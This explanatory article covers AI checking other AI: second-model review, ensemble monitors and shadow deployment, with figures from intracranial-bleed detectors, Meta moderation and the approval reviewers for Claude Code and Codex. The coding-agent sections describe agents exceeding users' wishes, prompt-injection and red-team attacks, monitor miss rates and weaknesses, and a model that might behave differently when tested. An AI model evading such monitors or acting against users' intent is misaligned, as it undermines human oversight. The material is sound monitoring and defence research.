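# Checking deployed AI decision systems with other systems: algorithmic peer review, ensemble monitors and shadow deployment

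## What it means for one system to check another

An organisation that lets an AI system make or shape decisions can use other AI systems to check it. A second model may review each decision, a group of models may do the same task in parallel, or a complete rival system may run on live cases without affecting them. These are all ways to supervise a system that people already rely on, before anyone knows which of its decisions are wrong.

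In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) studied a Danish hospital that uses commercial software to find bleeding inside the skull. Over three months, its emergency department produced 844 usable head scans, 63 of which showed a bleed. The software marked 55 of those and missed 8. It also marked 203 scans that showed no bleed, so only about one mark in five was right. A first-year radiology resident who read the same scans missed 3 bleeds and raised 72 false alarms. The software only marks a scan as a suspected bleed or not, so clinicians can't tell from the marks alone which are the 55 correct ones and which are the 203 false alarms. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes this situation as common, with many clinical AI tools running with little monitoring and clinicians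 having to work out for themselves which outputs to trust.

The hospital could add a second system in at least three ways. It could send each scan and the software's result to another model, which confirms or disputes the result before a doctor acts on it. It could run five other bleed detectors on the same scan and show the doctor how many gave the same answer. Fang, Johnston and colleagues tested this design at Stanford in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025). Or it could install a rival product, feed it every scan and store the answers where no doctor sees them, then compare the two products after a few months.

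In each arrangement, the primary system is the software whose results reach the doctor. A checker is any separate model or program whose output people use to judge the primary system. The reviewing model, the five detectors and the hidden competing model are all checkers, although they do quite different jobs.

### Is this decision wrong, or is this system worse?

A doctor reading a scan wants to know, while there is still time to act, whether the software's result for that patient is wrong. The hospital's management wants to know whether the software makes more mistakes than it used to, or more than another product would. Management needs many cases to find out, but it can wait months and doesn't need to know which scans the software got wrong.

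The management's question is hard to answer because a bleed detector's sensitivity (the share of real bleeds that it marks) can fall without the software getting worse. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 81.5% for one detector over a year and 48,208 scans, compared with 93.6% when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it. But its specificity, the share of clean scans that it leaves unmarked, was 97.4%, compared with 92.3% at clearance. A stricter cut-off for marking a scan would lower sensitivity and raise specificity in this way. The mix of patients matters too. The software found 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 mm but 75.2% of small ones, and 86.8% of acute bleeds but 66.8% of chronic ones. A hospital that sees many small, chronic bleeds will therefore get a lower sensitivity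 from the same software.

Comparing a system with its own past results, or with the figures from its approval, is inconclusive partly because the patients differ. Comparing it with another system on the same cases removes that difference. Banks and other users of predictive models call an alternative kept for this purpose a challenger model. Antulov and colleagues would have liked to have one. Their hospital ran version 1.0 of its software, and the FDA clearance for version 3.0 lists better figures, but two versions of the product cannot run at once.

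A system's decisions can also be compared with those of people. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that public agencies reserve a random set of cases for people to decide, which they call prospective benchmarking. Random selection matters because staff might otherwise reserve the easy cases, or the hard ones, and the comparison would be of little use.

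### Before the decision, beside it, or after it

The two questions require checks at different times. A reviewing model placed between the primary system and the doctor can stop a bad result before it does harm, but every case must wait for the review. That delay may be acceptable for a benefit claim, but it is less acceptable for a suspected stroke, where the doctor needs to exclude a bleed before giving a drug that dissolves clots.

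An ensemble monitor avoids most of the wait because it consists of several models that do the primary system's task in parallel. Their agreement with the primary system serves as a measure of confidence, which the doctor gets at about the same time as the result.

Shadow deployment means running a system on live inputs and recording its outputs without using them. In medicine, a study that does this and keeps the outputs from clinicians is usually called a silent trial. The shadow system runs alongside the primary system, but people judge the results afterwards, so it cannot help the patient being treated. A related exercise, shadow simulation, estimates what would have happened if people had acted on another system's decisions. The estimate may come from replaying old cases, from statistics or from a simulator.

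| Check | When its result is available | Need for true answers | Need for access | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by a second model | Before the decision takes effect | None for each case; some to measure how good the reviewer is | The case and the primary system's result, sometimes its stated reasons | One extra run per case, while the case waits |
| Ensemble monitor | Beside the decision | None for each case; many to train the models and set the alarm level | The case and the primary system's result | Several extra runs per case, in parallel |
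| Shadow deployment | After the decision | None to run it; some to say which system was right | The live stream of cases | A full second system for as long as the trial lasts |
| Shadow simulation | After the decision | Past outcomes, plus assumptions about outcomes that nobody observed | Records of past cases and decisions | Batch work with no deadline |

None of these checks requires access to the primary system's internals, so they can be used on commercial products that don't provide it. Researchers can also estimate how sure a model is of an answer in other ways, for example by adjusting the probabilities in its final layer until they match observed frequencies, or by running it many times with random parts of the network switched off to see whether the answer changes. Fang and colleagues point out that such methods need the training data, the model's weights or its intermediate outputs,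 and a hospital that buys a closed product has none of these.

### Counting caught errors and false flags

When a checker flags some decisions and passes others, every decision falls into one of four cells: the primary system was right or wrong, and the checker flagged the decision or did not. The counts below come from Fang and colleagues' test of an FDA-cleared bleed detector on 2,919 scans. A flag here means that at least one of the five monitoring models gave a different answer from the primary system. (The researchers' own alarm rule asks for more disagreement than that, and so flags fewer scans.)

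| | Primary system wrong | Primary system right |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the decision | 454 (caught errors) | 848 (false flags) |
| Checker does not flag it | 138 (missed errors) | 1,479 (correctly passed) |

Three rates follow from the cells.

- The catch rate is the share of the primary system's errors that the checker flags: 454 / (454 + 138), or 77%.
- The false-flag rate is the share of its correct decisions that the checker flags: 848 / (848 + 1,479), or 36%.
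- Flag precision is the share of flagged decisions that are in fact wrong: 454 / (454 + 848), or 35%.

None of these measures means much alone. A program that flags every decision has a catch rate of 100% but is useless. Its flag precision would equal the primary system's error rate, which was 20% on these scans. The flag precision of 35% is higher than that, so the flags are informative, but about two in three still send a doctor back to a correct result.

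Flag precision also depends on how often the primary system errs, over which the checker has no control. If the primary system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the checker has catch rate *c* and false-flag rate *f*, then

flag precision = *ce* / (*ce* + *f*(1 − *e*)).

With the catch rate and false-flag rate above and an error rate of 20%, this gives the 35% in the table. If the same checker watched a primary system that errs in only 2% of cases, flag precision would fall to about 4%, with about 23 false flags for every error caught. The Danish figures show the same effect in the primary system itself. That software found 87% of bleeds and left 74% of clean scans unmarked, but only 7.5% of the scans contained a bleed, so false alarms outnumbered real ones. As a primary system improves, its checker needs a lower false-flag rate for the warnings to be worth reading.

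### When the true answer is late or missing

Filling in the four cells requires knowing which decisions were wrong, and in daily use nobody knows that. The Danish study got its true answers, or labels, from two senior neuroradiologists who both read all 844 scans. They agreed on 842, so experts can determine the right answer for this task. But few hospitals can spare two specialists to re-read every scan, and as Fang and colleagues note, most evaluations of this kind cover only a small part of the work.

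Chavoshi and colleagues had three residents label 500 examinations by hand, then used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the answer from the written reports on all the others. On 100 test reports, the extraction had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 97%. Because bleeds are rare, even a small error rate on clean reports could distort the results. If the extraction mistook 3% of clean reports for bleeds, it would have created more than 1,300 false bleeds in a collection with 3,136 labelled bleeds in total. The software would then have been marked as missing many bleeds that did not exist. A hundred reports are too few to establish the error rate precisely, and the researchers removed uncertain cases, which probably helped. Still, some of the gap between 81.5% and 93.6% may come from labelling errors. The labels were also produced too late to help any of the patients.

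In other fields, some outcomes are never observed. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, so its records show which approvals were mistaken but not which refusals were. Statisticians call outcomes that are observed only for some decisions selective labels. Waiting longer or paying for more experts does not reveal the missing outcomes.

Agreement between systems is attractive because it can be measured immediately, for every case, and without labels, but it can prove only a limited amount. On a yes-or-no task, if two systems give different answers, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If they give the same answer, either both are right or both are wrong. Counting agreements therefore cannot reveal shared errors, which are cases that both the primary system and the checker get wrong.

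All five monitoring models agreed with the primary system 1,617 times on Fang and colleagues' scans, and 138 of those results were wrong. The error rate was 8.5% when all the models agreed, compared with 20% overall. A doctor could reasonably have more confidence in these results but should still check them.

Agreement may also help show whether a system has become worse over time. Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could track the level of agreement daily, weekly or monthly and investigate when it shifts, though they did not test this. A shift alone would not show that the system had become worse, since new scanners or a different mix of patients could also cause one. And if the primary system and the monitors all got worse on the same cases, the level of agreement might hardly change.

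### Oversight programs and the name "peer review"

The general idea is older than these designs. In 2016 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed "oversight programs" to monitor and audit operational AI programs. Their paper *Keeping AI Legal* argues that auditors, inspectors and police cannot supervise these operational programs unaided, because the programs make many decisions on their own, lack transparency and may change often. Their opinion piece in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, calls the oversight programs AI Guardians and describes several roles for them. An interrogator would investigate why a company's drones keep crashing, and an auditor would examine a hospital system's treatment recommendations. A monitor would watch for a self-driving car learning from other traffic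 to break the speed limit, and an enforcer would act on warnings that people had ignored. Humans would have the final say over all of them.

The Etzionis also held that a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, and gave the household circuit breaker as an example. The analogy works for the speeding car, because its speed is easy to compare with the limit. It works less well for a brain scan, because no simple quantity crosses a threshold when the software misses a bleed, so a checker has to be able to find bleeds itself. How simple a checker can be depends on whether recognising a wrong decision is easier than making a right one.

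Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, took up the proposal that algorithms watch other algorithms and argued that they should monitor behaviour. He thought source code reveals little about a machine-learning system because faults such as discrimination often arise from the interaction of the program with data. He also wanted continuous monitoring in real conditions, because an AI system might behave differently during tests before launch, just as some car makers fitted software that kept emissions controls working properly only during official tests. These were proposals, and neither Rahwan nor the Etzionis reported a working checker with a measured catch rate.

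The vocabulary has still not settled. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* likens the five-model monitor to a second opinion, a term that also fits a single reviewing model. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found repeated calls in three workshops and a literature review for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

"Algorithmic peer review" has no agreed definition. Here it means that a second model reviews a primary system's individual decisions. Two other uses of "peer review" can mislead readers who search for the term. One is the use of AI to referee scientific papers, as in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, which proposes a language model as the frontline reviewer for academic journals. The other is the review of a whole system by human experts before launch, as in the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated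 Decision Systems*.

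## Review of individual decisions by a second model

Whoever sets up algorithmic peer review has to choose what information the reviewing model receives, how it reaches a verdict and what happens to the case afterwards. These choices affect what share of bad decisions the review catches and how many good ones it delays.

The best-documented examples come from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. A careless command can delete files or publish a password, so agents usually asked the user's permission before each risky step. In March and April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a mode in which a second model grants or refuses permission instead.

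### From the case to the verdict

Anthropic launched its version on 24 March (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps. Fixed rules first allow actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file, or editing one inside the user's project, where the user can inspect and undo the edit. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews all other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's commentary or the output of earlier commands. It is instructed to work out what a command would really do and whether the user authorised it. Its instructions also include more than twenty rules for blocking and a few exceptions, which customers can edit.

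The reviewer forms its verdict in up to two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model gets the same material again, with an instruction to reason carefully before answering. Most actions never need this second stage, which is longer and more expensive.

When the final verdict is to block, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and refers the matter to the user.

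OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can run commands without asking for permission. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a reviewer that approves or refuses requests to act outside the sandbox. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer route. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

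Both designs leave many actions unreviewed, which limits what they can catch. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the agent continues without review whenever the sandbox permits a command. If 10% of harmful actions never reach the reviewer and it catches 90% of the rest, it catches 81% of the total.

Depending on the organisation's needs, software can respond to a verdict by releasing the case, holding it, sending it to a person or reversing the decision. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses language models to release cases. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), these models remove posts from the human reviewers' queue when they are highly confident that a post breaks no rule. This saves staff time, but a mistake can leave a harmful post online that no person has reviewed.

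### Deciding afresh or criticising the first answer

A reviewer can redo the whole case without access to the first answer, and software then compares the two answers. Or the reviewer can read the first answer, and perhaps the reasons for it, and look for a fault.

A blind reviewer cannot defer to the first answer, but it has to be good at the task itself. Suppose a primary system and a blind reviewer each get 2% of yes-or-no cases wrong, and their errors are unrelated. The reviewer then catches 98% of the primary system's errors, but half of its flags are false because it makes as many errors of its own as it catches. If the reviewer gets 10% of cases wrong, it still catches 90% of the errors, but only about one flag in six is right. In practice the two systems will often fail on the same cases, which lowers the catch rate.

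A reviewing model may notice that a stated reason contradicts the file, or that a command deletes more than the user asked for, without being able to do the job itself. But a fluent explanation may make a wrong decision look right, and a reviewer that reads it might let the error through.

There is little published evidence on how much this affects the reviewers of coding agents. Anthropic tried giving its reviewer the agent's messages and command output as well. The reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had wanted, although Anthropic doesn't say by how much. Anthropic thinks a longer transcript is harder to read and lets the agent's framing influence the verdict more. Because Anthropic added both kinds of material at once, the result can't separate the two explanations.

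Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer only the commands. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for, because their requests were not included in its input. So there is a case for withholding the primary system's arguments, but the reviewer still needs enough context to determine the right decision. An organisation could have the reviewer record its own answer before reading the primary system's reasons, though this requires a second run.

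Withholding the agent's messages doesn't make the reviewer independent of the agent. Both companies use a reviewer from the same developer as the agent, and model judges can favour models similar to themselves.

### When a flag is worth the cost of a review

A checker that gives a probability of error, and not just a yes or no, leaves open how high the probability must be before someone looks at the case. The usual rule is to flag a decision when

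*pL* > *r*,

where *p* is the probability that the decision is wrong, *L* is the cost of letting the error through and *r* is the cost of a review. Put differently, the threshold for *p* is *r*/*L*. If a benefits office spends £20 on each review and a wrong decision costs £500, it should flag any decision with more than a 4% chance of being wrong. The rule assumes that a review always puts the error right. If it does so only in a share *q* of cases, the condition becomes *qpL* > *r*, and the office should flag fewer decisions.

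Explaining these costs to a language model and letting it decide what to flag is risky, because knowing the costs may change its probability estimates. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) reports on a study by Kudum and colleagues in which language models reviewed software changes and stated the probability that each would fail. When the models were told what a mistake would cost, their stated probabilities moved by up to 9.6 percentage points, even though the software change and the evidence were the same. A shift of that size could easily move a case across the benefits office's 4% threshold.

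The remedy is to ask the model only for a probability, without mentioning costs, and to apply the threshold in ordinary code. This keeps the costs from distorting the estimate but doesn't make it accurate. The organisation still has to check, on cases where it knows the answer, whether decisions that the model gives a 4% chance of being wrong are wrong about 4% of the time.

Suppose a primary system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, and its checker has a catch rate of 70% and a false-flag rate of 3%.

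| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 2,940 | 4,340 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 95,060 | 95,660 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 4,340 flagged decisions, 32% are real errors. If staff resolve every flagged case correctly, which is a generous assumption, 600 errors remain and the error rate falls from 2% to 0.6%. If they correct only 80% of the real errors and wrongly overturn 5% of the correct decisions they review, 280 of the flagged errors remain and staff create 147 new ones. The total is then 1,027 errors, about half the original number.

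The table also shows when this checker is worth using. Among the flagged cases, it takes about 3.1 reviews to find one error, so if an error costs less than 3.1 times as much as a review, the organisation should ignore the flags. Among the unflagged cases, about one in 160 is wrong, so if an error costs more than 160 times as much as a review, the organisation should review every case. The checker is useful between those limits, although the cost of running it narrows the range somewhat. These figures again assume that every review gets the case right.

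The organisation should not let this checker reverse decisions automatically. On a yes-or-no task, that would correct 1,400 errors but turn 2,940 right decisions into wrong ones, raising the total from 2,000 errors to 3,540. Automatic reversal reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the flags are right. It can still make sense when fewer are right if one kind of error is much worse than the other, such as a missed bleed compared with a false alarm.

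### How often action-approving models are wrong

In Anthropic's two-stage system, the quick stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real actions from the company's employees. The careful stage cut this to 0.4%, but it also released some dangerous actions that the quick stage had stopped. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

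The share of blocks that are justified depends on how common dangerous actions are, which Anthropic doesn't report. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the full process would have a flag precision of about 17%, so roughly five blocks in six would stop something harmless. With the quick stage alone, flag precision would be about 1%. A false block matters less here than in a hospital, because usually the agent just has to try again, which takes up nobody's time.

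Anthropic published more results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its announcement that auto mode would become the default for its individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026. The table compares these figures with the earlier ones and OpenAI's.

| Reviewer and test cases | Dangerous cases blocked | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: 52 real actions that went too far | 83% | Anthropic |
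| Auto mode: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 94.3% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode: 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 89% | Anthropic, with testers from a research vendor |
| Auto mode: synthetic attacks, after improvements to the reviewer | 93% | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic |
| Auto-review: synthetic actions that go too far | 90.3% | Trębacz and colleagues, at OpenAI |
| Auto-review: synthetic cases of hostile instructions planted in outside content | 99.3% | Trębacz and colleagues, at OpenAI |
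| Auto-review: hard cases from a set called MonitoringBench | 96.1% | Trębacz and colleagues, at OpenAI |

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the two products, because the 83% comes from real sessions and OpenAI's 90.3% from invented ones, and nobody knows how closely the invented cases resemble real ones. The results also depend on which categories are included. OpenAI's 99.3% covers attempts to run hostile code, expose secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%, although they considered many of the extra misses not serious enough to block. The MonitoringBench figure is based on a more lenient rule, under which a whole run counts as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it.

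The 83% is the most realistic figure in the table but also the least precise, because it is based on only 52 cases. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

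OpenAI's false-flag figure is harder to interpret. In a sample of requests that users had approved, its reviewer approved 99.1% and refused 0.9%. The 0.9% is the false-flag rate only if the users were right every time. Anthropic found that its own users approve 97% of permission requests, and it thinks many do so by reflex. If OpenAI's users do the same, some of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct.

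#### Against people, and against attackers

Whether an 11% or 17% miss rate is tolerable depends on what the reviewer replaces. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through, each saw one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

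Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. Together they would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed, so the commands that got past the model were apparently harder for people to catch too. Asking a person to approve every command as well would therefore have added little protection.

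This was a fairly strong test of how well people and the model catch bad commands, since both reviewed the same ones. The results don't include a false-flag rate for either, and testers in someone else's environment may be less careful than developers whose own files are at risk. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review important changes to live systems.

Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Another model graded the harm done in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already selected for examination. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But those sessions weren't a random sample, and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, contain a block,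 and presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but false blocks alone could explain that figure. If 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a one in ten chance of at least one false block.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode against synthetic attacks. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mostly by giving it more information about the user's environment, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had no access to. On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these attacks were harsher than anything its agent would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't describe ordinary use.

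Another company, Trajectory Labs, measured how often planted instructions succeeded in hijacking an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running with auto mode. The reviewer had almost nothing left to stop, however, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no added safeguards. A reviewer's contribution is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewer and 5.83% with auto-review. Anthropic commissioned this comparison with its competitor, and OpenAI had released a newer version of auto-review by the time the results came out.

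None of these figures is fully independent. The developers produced most of them, and the outside firms worked for Anthropic, which published the results. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's reviewer doesn't guarantee security and isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

### Meta's second opinion before removing posts

In January 2025 Meta announced that it had begun using language models to give a second opinion on some content before taking action against it. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of these actions may have been mistakes. When the review catches such a mistake, a post that breaks no rule stays up.

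Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States halved between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the reduction had grown to more than 75%.

The second opinion may have helped, but Meta changed much else at the same time. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave others more signals, and raised the confidence required to remove a post. For less severe violations, it relied more on user reports before acting. It also required several layers of review for some removals, but Meta doesn't say how much this contributed.

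Social Media Today pointed out that a platform that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement doesn't improve. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Meta took down less content overall while violent content and harassment became more common on Facebook. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to people sharing more of such content and partly to its own efforts to reduce mistakes.

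The share of removals that are wrong is more informative than the number of mistakes, because it doesn't fall automatically when removals do. If that share had also fallen by three quarters, it would have gone from 10–20% to 2.5–5%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures, with more than 90% of removals correct on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, which leaves about one in ten wrong. The United States may differ from the rest of the world, and Meta may have made the two estimates differently, but the comparison suggests that much of the reported fall in mistakes came from removing less.

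Progress since then has been modest. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of correct removals at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. In between, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period, which the reviews in place evidently didn't prevent.

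These are all Meta's own estimates, and they can't isolate the effect of the second opinion. Stricter thresholds also raise the share of correct removals, and Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that its count of wrongful removals includes mistakes by human reviewers. A fair test would send a random half of the proposed removals to the language model and compare the mistakes in the two halves.

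Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual move to "AI-first" enforcement, in which language models would make the decisions they used to check. The models would then need a checker of their own. Meta says that it compares each model with its most experienced reviewers before deployment and that people will keep the final say on appeals against disabled accounts. It also reports that in an early test on sexual solicitation, the new systems found more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

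Meta has also begun using AI to measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If similar models both remove posts and count what is left, the posts they misjudge could also be missing from the statistics. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, called the wider change promising but asked for more assessment, openness about the findings and independent oversight.

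### Two reviewers for a bleed detector

Hospitals often already have a second reader, because a radiologist writes a report on every scan. Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues describe a prototype that uses those reports to check a commercial bleed detector in *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*. RADAR stores the detector's result and waits for the finished report. Five small language models then read the report's conclusion and decide whether it describes a bleed. If at least three agree, their answer becomes the reference for judging the detector. Staff can use a web page to inspect the scans on which the detector and the reference differ.

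The prototype ran for nine months on about 16,000 scans from eighteen hospitals. The researchers measured agreement between the language models with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.73 for the group but ranged from 0.14 to 0.78 between individual models, so some models read the reports poorly. The researchers removed the weakest models and checked the consensus against experts' reading of some of the reports. They don't say in their conference abstract how many of the detector's errors RADAR found.

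In a larger study, *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) had nine language models read the reports on 29,766 head scans. The best two, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, reached an AUC of 0.78. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.78 is unimpressive for reading a conclusion that a doctor has already written. Chavoshi and colleagues got much better results from GPT-4o, but on just 100 test reports and after removing uncertain cases. Flanders and colleagues found no significant difference between three ways of combining the models, and judged a combination more reliable than any single model.

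RADAR has two limits that better language models wouldn't remove. It treats the radiologist's report as correct, so it records a success when the radiologist and the detector both miss the same bleed. It also can't run until the report is written. In AuntMinnie's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, the Stanford researcher Chaudhari points out that such comparisons can only be retrospective. RADAR can therefore help a hospital's management, but not the doctor about to read the scan.

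A Stanford team led by Camila Gonzalez has tried a reviewer that works without the report. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* previewed the work before a conference talk in December 2025. The team took a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on images and text, and trained it further on the hospital's own scans and reports. For each scan, the model produces an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image so that similar scans get similar lists. The monitor measures how far a new scan lies from past scans that had no bleed and that the commercial detector had correctly left unmarked. A large distance suggests that the detector may have missed something, and the monitor doesn't have to identify or locate a bleed itself.

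The commercial detector missed 206 of 567 bleeds in the Stanford test scans. Adding the monitor raised sensitivity from 64% to 75%, or to 81% at a more cautious setting. Assuming the monitor only adds marks to scans that the detector left unmarked, it recovered about 64 of the missed bleeds (about 31%) at the first setting and about 98 (about 48%) at the second.

University researchers, not the detector's vendor, measured the results in both projects, so those results are more independent evidence about the primary system than the coding agent figures. But each team was testing a checker it had built itself. Carey describes the rise in false positives at Stanford only as moderate. Without the number, a hospital can't work out how many healthy patients' scans its doctors would have to re-read for each extra bleed they found.

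## Ensembles that monitor a primary model

Gonzalez also worked with Fang and colleagues on the Stanford monitor made of five bleed detectors. Each of the five has to detect bleeds, whereas her reviewing model only has to identify unusual scans. The ensemble takes more work to build, but it gives the hospital a graded signal, because from zero to five detectors can agree with the commercial product.

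### Voting on the answer, or reporting agreement

An ensemble monitor leaves the primary system's answer in place. Most ensembles in machine learning instead combine the outputs of several models for the same task, by a vote or an average, into a single answer that replaces the primary system's.

Sully AI, a medical AI company, built an ensemble of the voting kind from language models. Kumthekar, Tilley and colleagues (2025), in *Second Opinion Matters*, describe how it works. A triage model reads a medical question and picks the relevant specialties. A language model for each specialty then gives a probability for every possible answer, and the system combines these with a weighted geometric mean:

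*P*(*x*) ∝ *p*₁(*x*)^*w*₁ × *p*₂(*x*)^*w*₂ × …

Here *p*₁(*x*) is the probability that the first specialist model gives to answer *x*, and the weights *w* add up to 1. If a question has two possible answers, and two equally weighted specialists give the first answer 90% and 50%, its combined probability is 75%. The system then raises the probability of answers that several specialists ranked highly. A final model reads the specialists' reasoning and the combined probabilities and gives one answer.

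On MedXpertQA, a set of hard medical questions, the ensemble got about 61% right, compared with about 53% for OpenAI's o3, the best single model in the test. But the company tested its own product, and it used samples of 500 questions. On another question set, MedMCQA, the improvement over o3 is 9.1 percentage points in the paper's abstract but 2.7 in its results table. The ensemble also runs several models for each question, so some of the gain may come simply from using more computing.

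A vote gives an answer even when nobody is available to settle a disagreement, but a doctor who sees only that answer can't tell whether the models all agreed. A monitor shows whether they did, but somebody has to act on that information.

### How the members come to differ

Five identical copies of a model would always agree, so comparing them would not reveal errors. Developers can make models differ by changing the random values that training starts from, the training data or its order, or the architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers).

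A deep ensemble is a set of networks that share an architecture and a training set but start from different random weights. Bagging instead trains each network on its own random sample of the data. Deep ensembles usually have better accuracy and calibration than bagging, according to *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021). In a calibrated model, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Single neural networks tend to be overconfident, and averaging an ensemble's predictions corrects much of this.

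A developer can turn its own product into a deep ensemble by training the model several times, but the buyer of a closed product lacks the access to do so.

Fang and colleagues instead trained their own five networks on public data. The larger version of their monitor uses two ResNets and three DenseNets, two families of image-recognition network that connect their layers differently. The researchers took networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, adapted them to three-dimensional scans, and trained all five on the same 18,370 head scans from a 2019 bleed-detection competition. The networks therefore differ mainly in architecture. If the competition's scans contain few bleeds of some rare type, all five networks were trained on few examples of it.

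An ensemble built by training the product repeatedly would show whether its answer depended on chance events in training. An ensemble of independent networks shows whether other models reach the same answer, so it can reveal a fault that every copy of the product would share. It is hard to establish how independent these networks are from the product, because the vendor doesn't disclose its training data. Fang and colleagues couldn't find out whether the vendor had also used the competition's scans, although the licence limits them to non-commercial use.

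The researchers had more control over a second primary system, the open-source model that was runner-up in the competition. They retrained it on half of the scans and trained the monitor on the other half, so the two shared no training scans. The results were similar to those for the commercial product.

### Two alarm rules for the same monitor

Fang and colleagues released their study as a preprint in May 2025, and npj Digital Medicine published it that October. By the preprint's counts, 532 of the commercial product's 592 errors were missed bleeds and 60 were clean scans wrongly marked as bleeds, so the product found only about 60% of the bleeds. A monitor for this product is useful mainly if it can find missed bleeds.

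Flagging a scan whenever any of the five networks disagrees with the product would catch 77% of these errors, but it would also send 1,302 scans, 45% of the total, for a closer look. In most of the missed errors, the bleed was extremely subtle or something else in the scan looked very much like one.

The researchers' own rule is stricter. According to AuntMinnie, they sort each result into one of three groups, which the doctor sees as green, yellow or red.

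| Product's result | Green: more confidence than usual | Yellow: the usual confidence | Red: less confidence than usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All 5 networks agree | 3 or 4 agree | 2 or fewer agree |
| No bleed | All 5 networks agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

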